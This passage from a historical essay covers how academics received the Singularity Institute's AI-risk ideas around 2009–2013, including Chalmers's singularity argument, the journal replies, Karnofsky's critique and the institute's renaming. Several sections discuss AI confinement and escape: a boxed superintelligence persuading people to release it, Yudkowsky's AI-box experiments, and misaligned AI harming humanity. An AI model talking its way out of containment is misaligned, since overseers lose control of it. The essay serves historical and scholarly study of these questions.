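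Most of the essay is about ethics. Keiper and Schulman used a definition from Yudkowsky, in which a friendly AI does what people ask, causes no involuntary pain, death or bodily alteration, and does not violate anyone's personal environment. They found this almost identical to the first two of Asimov's laws of robotics, except that the robot is supposed to *want* to obey. They then tested the definition on an imagined robot babysitter. When a child asks for ice cream, the robot knows that fat and sugar carry risks, but also that children need some fat, that this child is sad, and that ice cream might cheer him up. To be certain of doing right, it would have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology and parenting. If the child wants to climb a tree, the risk itself may be good for him. In a more serious case, an armed robot has a split second to decide whether to shoot a gunman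 who is about to shoot someone else. Both acting and not acting violate the definition, and the right choice changes if the gunman is a police officer.

Keiper and Schulman concluded that guaranteeing ethical behaviour would require somebody to "solve all of ethics" first. They thought dilemmas are part of any moral life and that more computing power would not remove them.

The examples work well against a fixed list of harms. By 2011, though, Yudkowsky's proposal was CEV, which has no such list, and Keiper and Schulman did not discuss it. Their point about dilemmas also applies to CEV. If thoughtful people go on disagreeing however much they learn, their extrapolated wishes will have a lot of what Yudkowsky called spread, and there will be little the AI may act on. That is a serious objection to the proposal, but it is not a reason to feel safer, because if nobody can say what a powerful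 machine should value, building one is more worrying.

They misread Yudkowsky on the danger of AI. He had written that an AI would not make speeches about humans being obsolete, because resentment and rebellion come from human tribal politics. They took him to mean that advanced machines would be "utterly unconcerned" with wiping people out. He thought a machine could destroy humanity without any ill feeling, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

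Keiper and Schulman also argued that a being without longings like ours "cannot be our friend". That may be true, but Yudkowsky used "Friendly" only to describe how a machine behaves. A stronger argument would be that a machine can't work out why a child wants ice cream unless it has wanted something itself. They did say that an AI without longings could not comprehend human ones, but gave no reason why it couldn't predict them.

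Keiper and Schulman's essay fits poorly with the view that transhumanism kept critics away. They disliked the transhumanist movement, treated Friendly AI as part of it, and gave this as a reason to write about Friendly AI. They said the movement was still fringe but had think tanks, a presence at Oxford and growing influence, and that its claims "should not go unanswered". Their second reason, unrelated to transhumanism, was that armed drones were becoming more autonomous, which made the morality of machines a practical question.

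### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, gave the subject its most careful academic treatment of these years. He first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. An invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Summit prompted him to think about it further, which led to *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

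Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He then argued as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also had the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. With these terms, Chalmers deliberately made the conclusion much weaker than a hard takeoff, so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was false.

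For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build AI, because some methods are easy to improve, as nearly every program is, while others are not. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, he observed, but getting better at reproducing doesn't lead to more intelligent children.

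The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion, and Chalmers identified the assumption it needs. He called this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last. Then

$$1.1^{49} \approx 107$$

so the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains shrink instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never gets much above a fifth, however many generations follow:

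$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

Yudkowsky raised the same issue with his comparison to Fermi's reactor, where the chain reaction would keep growing only if $k$ stayed above 1. Chalmers thought shrinking gains were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but he doubted that they would prevent an explosion. He argued that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer. He expected that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would be people or machines choosing not to go through with it.

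Someone at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is a teacher who is better than any existing teacher. Since teachers train teachers, a superteacher could train still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers found it instructive that the parody seems to fail because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different.

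Chalmers next wrote that if a powerful AI+ has the wrong values, people should expect a disaster, as judged by their own values. Even a system that prizes scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, he argued, would probably not leave humans alive in the long run. He also noted that an AI designed to satisfy human values might do so by changing them, a problem Hibbard acknowledged in his own design two years later.

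Chalmers was less sure than Yudkowsky that intelligence and goals are separate. For David Hume, a perfectly rational being could value anything, whereas for Kant a fully rational being is also moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He left open a step in the argument that the institute treated as settled, and gave philosophers a familiar way to dispute it.

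He also considered keeping a new AI in a simulated world until people had checked that it was safe, which he called a "leakproof singularity". He concluded this was impossible, or at least pointless. People must observe the AI to get any use out of it, and a superintelligence that understands human psychology could then persuade them to let it out. He still recommended the method for early systems, along with going slowly and designing the first AIs without the goal of creating successors.

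### What he took from the institute

Chalmers drew on the institute's work at several points in his paper. He credited Yudkowsky with a neat statement of the argument that faster computers would design still faster ones, and with a useful division of singularity believers into three schools. When discussing how a superintelligence might persuade people to release it, he cited experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out. On the problem of giving an AI the right values, he referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, which he said discussed most of the issues "in much more depth". Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, both of the institute, commented on the paper before publication.

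In 2010 the leading philosopher David Chalmers recommended Yudkowsky's treatise, published on a website in 2001, in a journal article. The choice was awkward because by 2006 Yudkowsky could hardly name a positive proposal in the treatise that he still believed. Chalmers's section on values does not discuss coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that had replaced it.

He did not endorse the institute's programme either. He called provably friendly AI an ideal to aim for, but thought it "optimistic" to expect that people would first reach superintelligence that way. He also noted that the treatise's specific advice assumed a particular kind of goal-based design, which the first AI might not have. Pei Wang made much the same objection to Muehlhauser.

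Chalmers said that academics had neglected the subject. Good was eminent, but few people paid attention to his 1965 article, and later discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and the institute's workshops. Chalmers named a few exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He suggested that the reason for the neglect was "perhaps the highly speculative flavor" of the idea. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) added that earlier discussions had often been "non-rigorous".

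This is one observer's view, and he offered no evidence for it, but his example of Good lends it some support. Academics ignored the intelligence explosion for 35 years before the institute existed, even though Good, who proposed the idea, was a respected statistician, so the institute's connections can't explain that neglect. Chalmers's standing didn't protect him from ridicule either. After his talk in New York, one blogger wrote that his problem was reading too much science fiction.

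### The replies in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*

At the closing party of the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed that the paper would suit a special issue. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) reported that there were enough commentaries for two issues, and Chalmers counted 26. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. Shulman and Bostrom wrote one of the commentaries together.

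Chalmers sorted them roughly by position. Four thought an intelligence explosion likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea. That is a far better reception than the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism", but it doesn't show what philosophers in general thought. Awret had invited many of the contributors, and he thanked Goertzel for advice on the issue. Chalmers's division by main subject is more informative:

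| Main subject | Number | Commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there will be AI or an intelligence explosion | 12 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McCorduck, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky, Prinz, Schmidhuber, Shulman and Bostrom, Tipler |
| How to handle one | 3 | Goertzel, Hanson, Yampolskiy |
| What one would be like | 3 | Hutter, Shanahan, Voorhees |
| Consciousness | 3 | Brown, Dennett, Kurzweil |
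| Personal identity | 3 | Blackmore, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton |
| Science fiction and theology | 2 | Broderick, Steinhart |

Only three of the 26 were mainly about the institute's question. Goertzel and Hanson wrote two of them, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote the third.

**Replies about the danger.** Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine with surveillance powers that would hold off further AI development until people understood it better. Chalmers replied that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time anyone finished one, somebody else would probably have a more intelligent machine that the nanny could not control. He argued that only an enormous coordinated project could avoid this, and that a single breakaway group could defeat the project.

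Hanson compared conflict between people and machines to conflict between generations. Older people give up power to younger ones but protect themselves through laws and contracts, and he thought humans could do the same with AIs. Chalmers pointed to the difference in power, citing what has happened between indigenous societies and invaders. A superintelligence might want nothing that people could offer and might have no reason to respect their laws. In 2010 he had already replied to Hanson that an AI's own laws might protect us no better than "our laws protect ants". He therefore thought Hanson's scheme would also need machines with roughly the right values, as the institute had been saying.

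Yudkowsky had tried out the idea of a leakproof singularity in informal experiments before it was discussed in a philosophy paper. Yampolskiy then linked it to the "confinement problem" of how to stop a program from passing on information, which computer security researchers had studied since 1973. He thought nobody should ever release a superintelligent AI, even one that seemed benign. Chalmers disagreed, arguing that someone would eventually release one and that it would be better if the first were benign.

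**Dennett, Prinz and Hutter.** Daniel Dennett's *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) praised Chalmers's singularity paper as a cunningly made mystery story. Dennett had long disagreed with Chalmers about consciousness, and most of his commentary continued that argument. Chalmers believes that knowing every physical fact about a brain would still leave its conscious experience unexplained. Dennett denied this and offered seven psychological reasons why Chalmers might cling to the belief. He dismissed the singularity briefly, calling thinking about it "a singularly imprudent pastime" because, he said, it distracts people from a worse threat, our growing enslavement to the internet. A reader quoted this dismissal in *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, a LessWrong discussion that Muehlhauser started in March 2012.

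Chalmers answered that a topic can be less important than another and still be important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands free to think about the internet. Dennett's one objection to the argument was that any human measure of intelligence will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. Neither of Dennett's points shows that a premise is false. Dennett's view did not soften, and in 2015 he compared the singularity to an urban legend.

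Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, borrowed an argument from Bostrom. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably run many simulations of people like us, so simulated people will greatly outnumber the rest and we are probably simulated ourselves. In that case the singularity has already happened. Prinz thought our creators would destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them, and that if we are not simulated, war, disease or environmental damage might well destroy us first. Neither danger involves a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unwatched, like the programs scientists leave running overnight. Superintelligent beings might run millions of universes at once and look only at the statistics, and they would have little to fear from those inside.

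Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, thought an intelligence explosion was near and asked whether anyone would notice it. He argued that if every mind and computer in a society sped up a thousandfold, the people inside would see everything around them keep pace and only the outside world slow to a crawl. Outsiders might miss it too, because information compressed as far as possible looks like random noise. Hutter therefore wanted a better definition of intelligence, to distinguish thinking better from thinking faster. Chalmers doubted that the speedup would be so uniform, since some processes would lag behind and reveal it. Hutter accepted more of the singularity idea than almost anyone else in the symposium, yet he chose to ask what it would look like, so believing in an intelligence explosion evidently did not make people share the institute's priorities.

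**Replies about whether AI is possible.** Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, argued that humans can do things no ordinary computer can, and that machines at the level of ordinary computers can never create machines above that level. Chalmers saw no good reason to accept the first claim. He added that even if humans are ordinary computers, that class includes both mice and Einstein, and nothing shows that Einstein was near the top of it. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought AI would lack understanding, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen thought it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought it would lack a culture. Chalmers said engineers could supply these. If Bringsjord or Greenfield were right, the danger would presumably never arise. But their arguments don't address the rest of the institute's case, including whether a superintelligent machine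 would be safe if one could be built.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, since he counted only steps of at least a fixed size. The real question is whether such steps will keep coming. This exchange came closest to the weakest point in the argument, but it suffered because a mix-up with the editors led the journal to print a faulty draft of McDermott's paper. McDermott also cited the widely held belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. People on the institute's side answered that this could be true without making an intelligence explosion implausible, and one of them reported that McDermott agreed. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought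 his case might largely depend.

Chalmers decided to give his evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Shulman and Bostrom. They pointed out that evolution may produce intelligence on only one planet in a vast number. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on one of those planets, so our own existence doesn't show that it evolves easily. They also offered ways to rescue part of the argument, such as citing the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. This is one of the clearest cases from the period of a philosopher revising a published argument in response to work by a researcher at the institute.

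The symposium did not make the subject entirely respectable. In it, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics require a singularity, because only superintelligent machines could manage the collapse of the universe. LessWrong readers found this absurd. One asked whether the institute should want to publish in philosophy journals at all if its work would appear alongside papers like Tipler's. Another said that journals often referee special issues lightly.

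### *Singularity Hypotheses*

The institute's largest appearance in academic print was in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, with a copyright date of 2012. Three of the four editors were philosophers and the fourth was a computer scientist. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote one chapter, and Muehlhauser and Helm wrote the one on machine ethics. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, wrote another about the mistake of imagining AIs as people. Yudkowsky contributed "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", which was a shortened version of his 2008 chapter, according to MIRI's *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013).

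The editors followed most chapters with another writer's short response. Hanson responded to Muehlhauser and Salamon, and the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú to Muehlhauser and Helm. Allen responded to Yudkowsky, and Allen and Wallach responded to Omohundro. In 2009, critics had accused Allen and Wallach of overlooking Friendly AI. Three years later, they were debating it in the same volume as Yudkowsky, who had invented it.

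In their introduction, the editors separated two ideas that critics of the institute often conflated. The first was Good's intelligence explosion, whose consequences they called "conceivably dire". The second, which they described as radically different, was the transhumanist hope that enhancement would free people from ageing and death. They published the institute's chapters under the first.

The section on concerns about superintelligence had five chapters. People at the institute or working with them wrote three, Omohundro wrote one, and the economist James Miller wrote one. University AI researchers and philosophers were more prominent elsewhere in the book, though Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, contributed a chapter on the threat from a reward-driven AGI. He also answered the AAAI panel's report, which opened the sceptics' section. Arel warned that simply dismissing human-level AI might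 prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

In that section, Bringsjord and two co-authors made a different argument from his earlier one. They argued that believers in the singularity had no good grounds for expecting it, because the case for it has the form of neither a sound logical proof nor a sound argument from evidence. They called such belief "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith alone, but they did not claim that the singularity would never come. Vinge and Michael Anissimov each replied.

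Horgan and Horvitz had also compared the singularity to religion, but they were discussing its appeal. Bringsjord and his co-authors asked whether the belief has any support, which is a fairer and harder question. Their argument counts against anyone who is confident that an intelligence explosion will happen. It has much less force against Chalmers's reason for studying the subject, which required only a 1% chance of one. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also wrote about faith, but she criticized the hope of living forever as software, so her chapter doesn't address the warning about AI.

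Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, recommended the book on its website to AI researchers and the public, and praised the range of its views without endorsing any of them. In his endorsement on the publisher's page, Hutter wrote in March 2013 that the singularity had "finally" become a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic", which implies that it had not been one in earlier years.

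## What people said at the time about the institute's reputation

Hutter wrote that the singularity had "finally" become an acceptable topic by 2013, which implies that it had not been one before. People around the institute had been discussing why for years, mostly on LessWrong. They gave five main reasons: the tie to transhumanism and Kurzweil, the word "Singularity" in the institute's name, Yudkowsky's lack of a degree and of working programs, his tone towards outsiders, and the shortage of refereed papers. Much of this is supporters' hearsay about what unnamed academics said, or their guesses about what academics thought.

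In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, wrote that he had been reading *Overcoming Bias*, the blog Hanson and Yudkowsky shared, for two years. His most important reason for not spending his life worrying about the singularity was that there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions that we already don't know how to answer". He left P versus NP alone for the same reason. This reason has nothing to do with embarrassment and is close to Chalmers's guess that the speculative flavour of the subject put academics off. But Aaronson was explaining his choice of research problems, and someone could make the same choice and also not want to be associated with the institute.

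### Transhumanism and Kurzweil

In *Apocalyptic AI* (Oxford University Press, 2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci treated popular predictions about intelligent machines as a religious movement. His main examples were the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He compared them with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, whose authors were unhappy with the present world and expected it to be replaced soon by one in which the faithful would have perfected bodies. In Kurzweil's and Moravec's version, people escape death by moving their minds into machines. Horvitz had made a briefer comparison with the Rapture in 2009. Geraci also argued that such promises can bring researchers prestige and funding, so an apocalyptic reputation need not be a handicap.

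The comparison fits the institute only partly, because Yudkowsky expected disaster by default. Geraci was also classifying ideas, not investigating why computer scientists avoided the institute.

An anonymous LessWrong user wrote that, in their experience, academics often confused the institute with Singularity University, a separate venture that later bought the institute's name. By this account, academics saw the university, which charged $25,000 for two months, as "some sort of scam" and Kurzweil's ideas about exponential change as naive. They assumed that the institute was behind all of it. The user wanted the institute to present its work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, as a separate attempt to solve a hard problem.

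Nobody can check who this user was or how many academics they had in mind. But Peter Gacs had made the same mistake under his own name when he told Kruel that LessWrong seemed to be influenced by Kurzweil's books, so the confusion was real. In both cases the problem was Kurzweil's forecasts. Academics were rarely reported as mentioning ageing, death or human enhancement, the subjects that define transhumanism.

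Transhumanists could be rude about the institute too. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, called it the "singhilarity institute" in the transhumanist *H+ Magazine* because he thought creating truly safe AI was utterly impossible.

### The word "Singularity"

In June 2012 Muehlhauser posted *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* on LessWrong. He described a potential supporter who had found the institute's website and sent its short summary to an AI researcher, asking whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technology, which the summary did not mention. The institute's own researchers mostly took no position on whether computing power would keep growing as it had. Muehlhauser concluded that the AI researcher had seen the word "Singularity" and stopped reading. He added that a friend in Britain avoided the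 word because people there thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

Muehlhauser blamed Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* for changing what "singularity" meant to most people. Before that, he wrote, it had meant an intelligence explosion or the arrival of superintelligence. One reader added that explaining the several kinds of singularity to someone who already associates the word with technology curves can sound like a doctrinal squabble within a strange sect.

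The story about the AI researcher reached readers third-hand, through the supporter and then Muehlhauser. A commenter on the same post pointed out that the summary's first paragraph said that AI beyond some threshold would "snowball". A researcher who skimmed only that far might have thought it fair to criticize Kurzweil's curves, in which case a new name would not have helped much.

Another commenter said they had seen "a prestigious academic type" dismiss the institute out of hand because of its name. This is the most direct testimony about the name from before 2013, but both the commenter and the academic are anonymous. Someone replied that the academic might have dismissed the institute anyway after reading more, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. Another reader objected that the institute was considering an expensive and risky change "on the basis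 of mere anecdote".

Readers also had reasons to keep the name. It attracted people, some of them clever, who already enjoyed thinking about the far future. The obvious alternatives had problems too. Several people wanted to avoid "Friendly" because outsiders would not know it was a technical term. One expected outsiders to think of androids built to be people's friends, or of some kind of therapy.

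### A missing degree and missing programs

The harshest remarks come from private messages that Kruel posted on LessWrong in 2010, before he began his interviews. One correspondent saw many reasons to doubt "a cult based around the haphazard musings of a high school dropout". The correspondent said that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program, that no real AI expert was alarmed, and that only a handful of researchers took Friendly AI seriously. The same person compared the institute's reasoning to filling in every unknown in an equation for the number of alien civilisations, concluding that aliens are all around us, and founding a church on that belief.

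Kruel described the people he quoted as academics who worked on reducing risks to human survival. He offered to identify his correspondents privately but would not publicly name the author of the "cult" message, so even the claim that this person was an academic depends on his word.

Part of the message was wrong. Yudkowsky said that he wrote his first program at five or six, on a home computer with 4K of memory, and Kruel added a warning that the message might contain falsehoods. Another user found a script on Yudkowsky's website that converted web pages. A sceptic replied that one possibly trivial script was hardly evidence of ability, and that a large published project or a programming contest score would be more convincing. The sceptic's weaker complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky had started designing a programming language called Flare but abandoned it after deciding it was the wrong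 problem.

The correspondent also recommended Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* as a better guide to the subject. A user who had read the book pointed out that it discusses Yudkowsky on page 192.

LessWrong readers disagreed about how much attention such a message deserved. One could not take it seriously because it consisted of insults without arguments. Another said that we can't tell from a scornful summary of someone's views whether there are good arguments behind it. A third wanted to know what percentage of academics felt this way, and why, instead of reading quotations Kruel had selected. Kruel answered that he had only meant to show that negative reactions existed. The messages do show that, and that at least one of his correspondents held Yudkowsky's lack of schooling against him, but they cannot show how common this was.

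### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell brought up credentials more politely and under his own name. He was not an academic, and he wanted to know whether people should donate to the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He still did not think the institute was a good choice for donors.

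In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. He told them that he knew too little about AI to trust his own intuitions, so he looked at how better-qualified people behaved (Karnofsky 2011). The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments. The people he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge disagreed with the institute, for much the same reasons as he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but few of them explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

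The institute's representatives named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as their most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal, without finding one. Both men were investors, so their support did not establish the institute's scientific standing. Karnofsky suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better translation software. The institute was reluctant to do this because publishing knowledge that helped people build AGI might be dangerous. This position was consistent, but it ruled out one of the easiest ways to impress AI researchers.

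Karnofsky then spoke to Tallinn and Dario Amodei by telephone. In the edited record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky said he didn't see much "in the way of technical credentials or accomplishments". Tallinn, a programmer, vouched for the team's intelligence. He also said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of AGI, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Amodei worried that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

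Karnofsky published his full assessment on LessWrong in May 2012, repeating that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* discusses that part of his post and reproduces his remarks on the institute's two best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil. People had pointed him to both men, but he had found no statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views. To Karnofsky, Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. The institute's defenders were therefore citing Kurzweil as a supporter only weeks before Muehlhauser publicly worried that Kurzweil's name was driving researchers away.

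Karnofsky also saw no qualifications or achievements suggesting that the staff were well suited to understanding AI or building a friendly one. They seemed to publish little per person and to spend their time on blog posts and rationality training. He was troubled by the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He also thought that the staff believed without good evidence that they were more rational than other people, and that they tended to fault the reasoning of people who rejected their arguments when they should have improved the arguments.

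Karnofsky also disagreed with the institute on technical grounds. He thought an advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. Tallinn had answered that somebody could connect such a system to a simple program that carried out its advice, making it as dangerous as any other AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky added that an error in the mathematics would do much the same damage whether the designers called the result a "tool" or an "agent". One reader, a systems administrator, said he routinely turned programs that answered questions into programs that acted on the answers, to save himself work. These replies give some reason to doubt that a tool would stay a tool, but Karnofsky had raised a real design question, and it would have remained open even if Yudkowsky had held a degree.

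Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* quoted Muehlhauser's response to a draft. Muehlhauser thought the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He still thought the institute deserved donations, and defended it at length in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. Karnofsky's post became the most upvoted article on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. One reader said it listed complaints that had long circulated on the site.

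Karnofsky's assessment is good evidence that a careful and sympathetic outsider found the institute's credentials weak, but poor evidence of why academics stayed away, because he treated their silence as a reason for doubt. If that silence contributed to the institute's bad reputation, the reputation can't fully explain why they stayed away.

### Tone towards outsiders

The fullest account of how Yudkowsky's manner affected people is *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics who signed himself Jonah S. on GiveWell's blog. He had met many clever people during his studies and wanted them to take threats to human survival more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. The student blamed statements that made Yudkowsky sound uniquely important. For example, Yudkowsky had said that if a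 meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety" and a colleague would watch for another Eliezer Yudkowsky. But he said he knew of nobody else then who could take over the project.

The student thought the damage spread in two ways. Listeners who find one claim absurd think less of the speaker, and then of everything else the speaker supports, including work on real dangers. People who have never heard the claim notice that others find it embarrassing and avoid the subject too. He concluded that donations to the institute might do more harm than good. Carl Shulman agreed that the institute had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was positive. The student had also complained to Vassar, and took his reply to mean that anyone such remarks could put off was too irrational to be worth having.

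The student was reporting what people he knew had told him rather than guessing, but he named none of them, and they were mathematicians, not AI researchers. That October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he admitted that his series of critical posts had suffered from bad public relations. In 2014 he added a note saying he had based the 2010 post on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still thought the concerns were legitimate but gave them less weight.

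Commenters on his post brought up the word "cult" unprompted by Kruel's correspondent. That summer a regular contributor, Roko, had left LessWrong after what one commenter called abuse. The commenter thought an outsider who read about the episode would reasonably conclude that "some loony cult thing" was going on. Two other readers applied the same two checklists for identifying cults, one of them by the sociologist Eileen Barker, and disagreed about whether LessWrong was probably a cult or probably not. So the accusation was familiar to the site's own readers, including some who liked its writing.

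Two of the other messages that Kruel posted have identifiable authors, and both complain about Yudkowsky himself. A postdoctoral researcher at Arizona State University wrote of an "extreme distaste" for him that made it hard to cooperate with any organisation he belonged to, and called this a personal matter. The researcher also directed a programme at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded with another transhumanist. A user identified the second author as the philosopher David Pearce, who was shocked by Yudkowsky's "bald assertion" that frogs have no moral status. Pearce had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association. Given these ties, transhumanism is very unlikely to have put either of them off. There is little testimony about tone, but it is better than the testimony about Kurzweil in one respect, because some of it comes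 from people describing their own reactions.

Some AGI researchers disliked the institute's message. Eray Ozkural, one of Kruel's interviewees, complained that the institute's supporters were "making AGI code look like a nuclear warhead" and asked whether they were trying to stop researchers like him from getting funding.

### The shortage of papers

The shortage of papers is the only one of the five reasons that anyone can check against a public list. Before 2012 that list included no journal articles, and the institute knew this hurt its standing. Its representatives told Karnofsky that Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish its ideas wherever they might fit, to improve its prestige and its contact with other thinkers. Karnofsky was unimpressed by the existing papers because they were mostly philosophy and he doubted their relevance to AI.

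In January 2012, LessWrong readers discussed how to answer accusations that the institute was arrogant. Muehlhauser had suggested that accomplishments such as Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter fan fiction might help. A commenter on *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* replied that fan fiction impresses only people who have read it, while several papers in a mainstream journal would raise the institute's status even among people who never read them.

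That is a plausible guess about other people's reactions. The shortage of papers could also have kept academics away without giving them a low opinion of the institute, because they would not have come across its work. The shortage explains less about people like Kruel's angry correspondent, who knew of Yudkowsky and rejected him anyway.

### Academics who lent their names

Some academics were willing to be associated with the institute. In March 2010 the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark joined its advisory board, where Nick Bostrom of Oxford had already been for a while. Wei Dai reported this in *everything-list and the Singularity* (2010), a post to the mailing list he had founded about the idea that every possible universe exists. He was surprised at first and then thought he should have expected it. When he started the list he had cited papers by Tegmark, Bostrom and Schmidhuber, and now all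 three had some connection with the institute or its Summit. Dai saw a strong correlation between interest in the list's subject and interest in the singularity.

His observation suggests that the institute attracted academics who, like Tegmark and Bostrom, already published on speculative questions and had less reason than most to worry about looking odd. But Dai overstated Schmidhuber's support when he wrote that Schmidhuber had "effectively declared" himself a believer by speaking at the 2009 Summit. Schmidhuber later told Kruel that efforts to allow only provably friendly AIs seemed doomed.

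When Muehlhauser became executive director, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He gave this as an example of the institute's bad management in the discussion of Karnofsky's post. A name on the advisory board is therefore weak evidence of how far a professor had engaged with Friendly AI, but it is some evidence of the institute's reputation, because an academic who found the institute embarrassing would not have let it print his name.

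The Summit also attracted established academics. Its speakers included Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal of MIT in 2008, the neuroscientists Terry Sejnowski in 2010 and Christof Koch in 2011, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in 2012. Sebastian Thrun spoke at the first Summit before he served on the AAAI panel. Wendell Wallach spoke at the second, two years before critics accused his book of neglecting Friendly AI. All of them agreed to appear on a programme with "Singularity" in its title, usually alongside Kurzweil. Karnofsky was right that few such speakers endorsed the institute's mission, but their presence is strong evidence that the name and the company of transhumanists did not keep all credible academics away. Some may have refused invitations for that reason, but no one says so in the testimony from these years.

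### The change of name in 2013

When Muehlhauser asked for suggestions in June 2012, he wrote that the institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within the next year. It changed its name seven months later. MIRI (2013) gave the immediate cause as the sale of the Summit conference to Singularity University. The institute had agreed at the time of the sale to find another name so that people would not confuse the two organisations.

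Some people confused the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. Someone at the institute once explained to a man selling a product that the institute had sold the Singularity Summit to the university. In his next email, the man suggested that the institute might want the product now that it had acquired the Summit. A LessWrong user had a friend in the Bay Area who claimed to know many people at the institute but kept naming people the user didn't know, because he meant the university.

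The agreement required the institute to change its name but let it choose the new one, and the institute did some market research. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be general. MIRI compared its choice with the plain names of university departments and research centres, such as the Stanford AI Laboratory, and added that the new name suited its move towards technical research.

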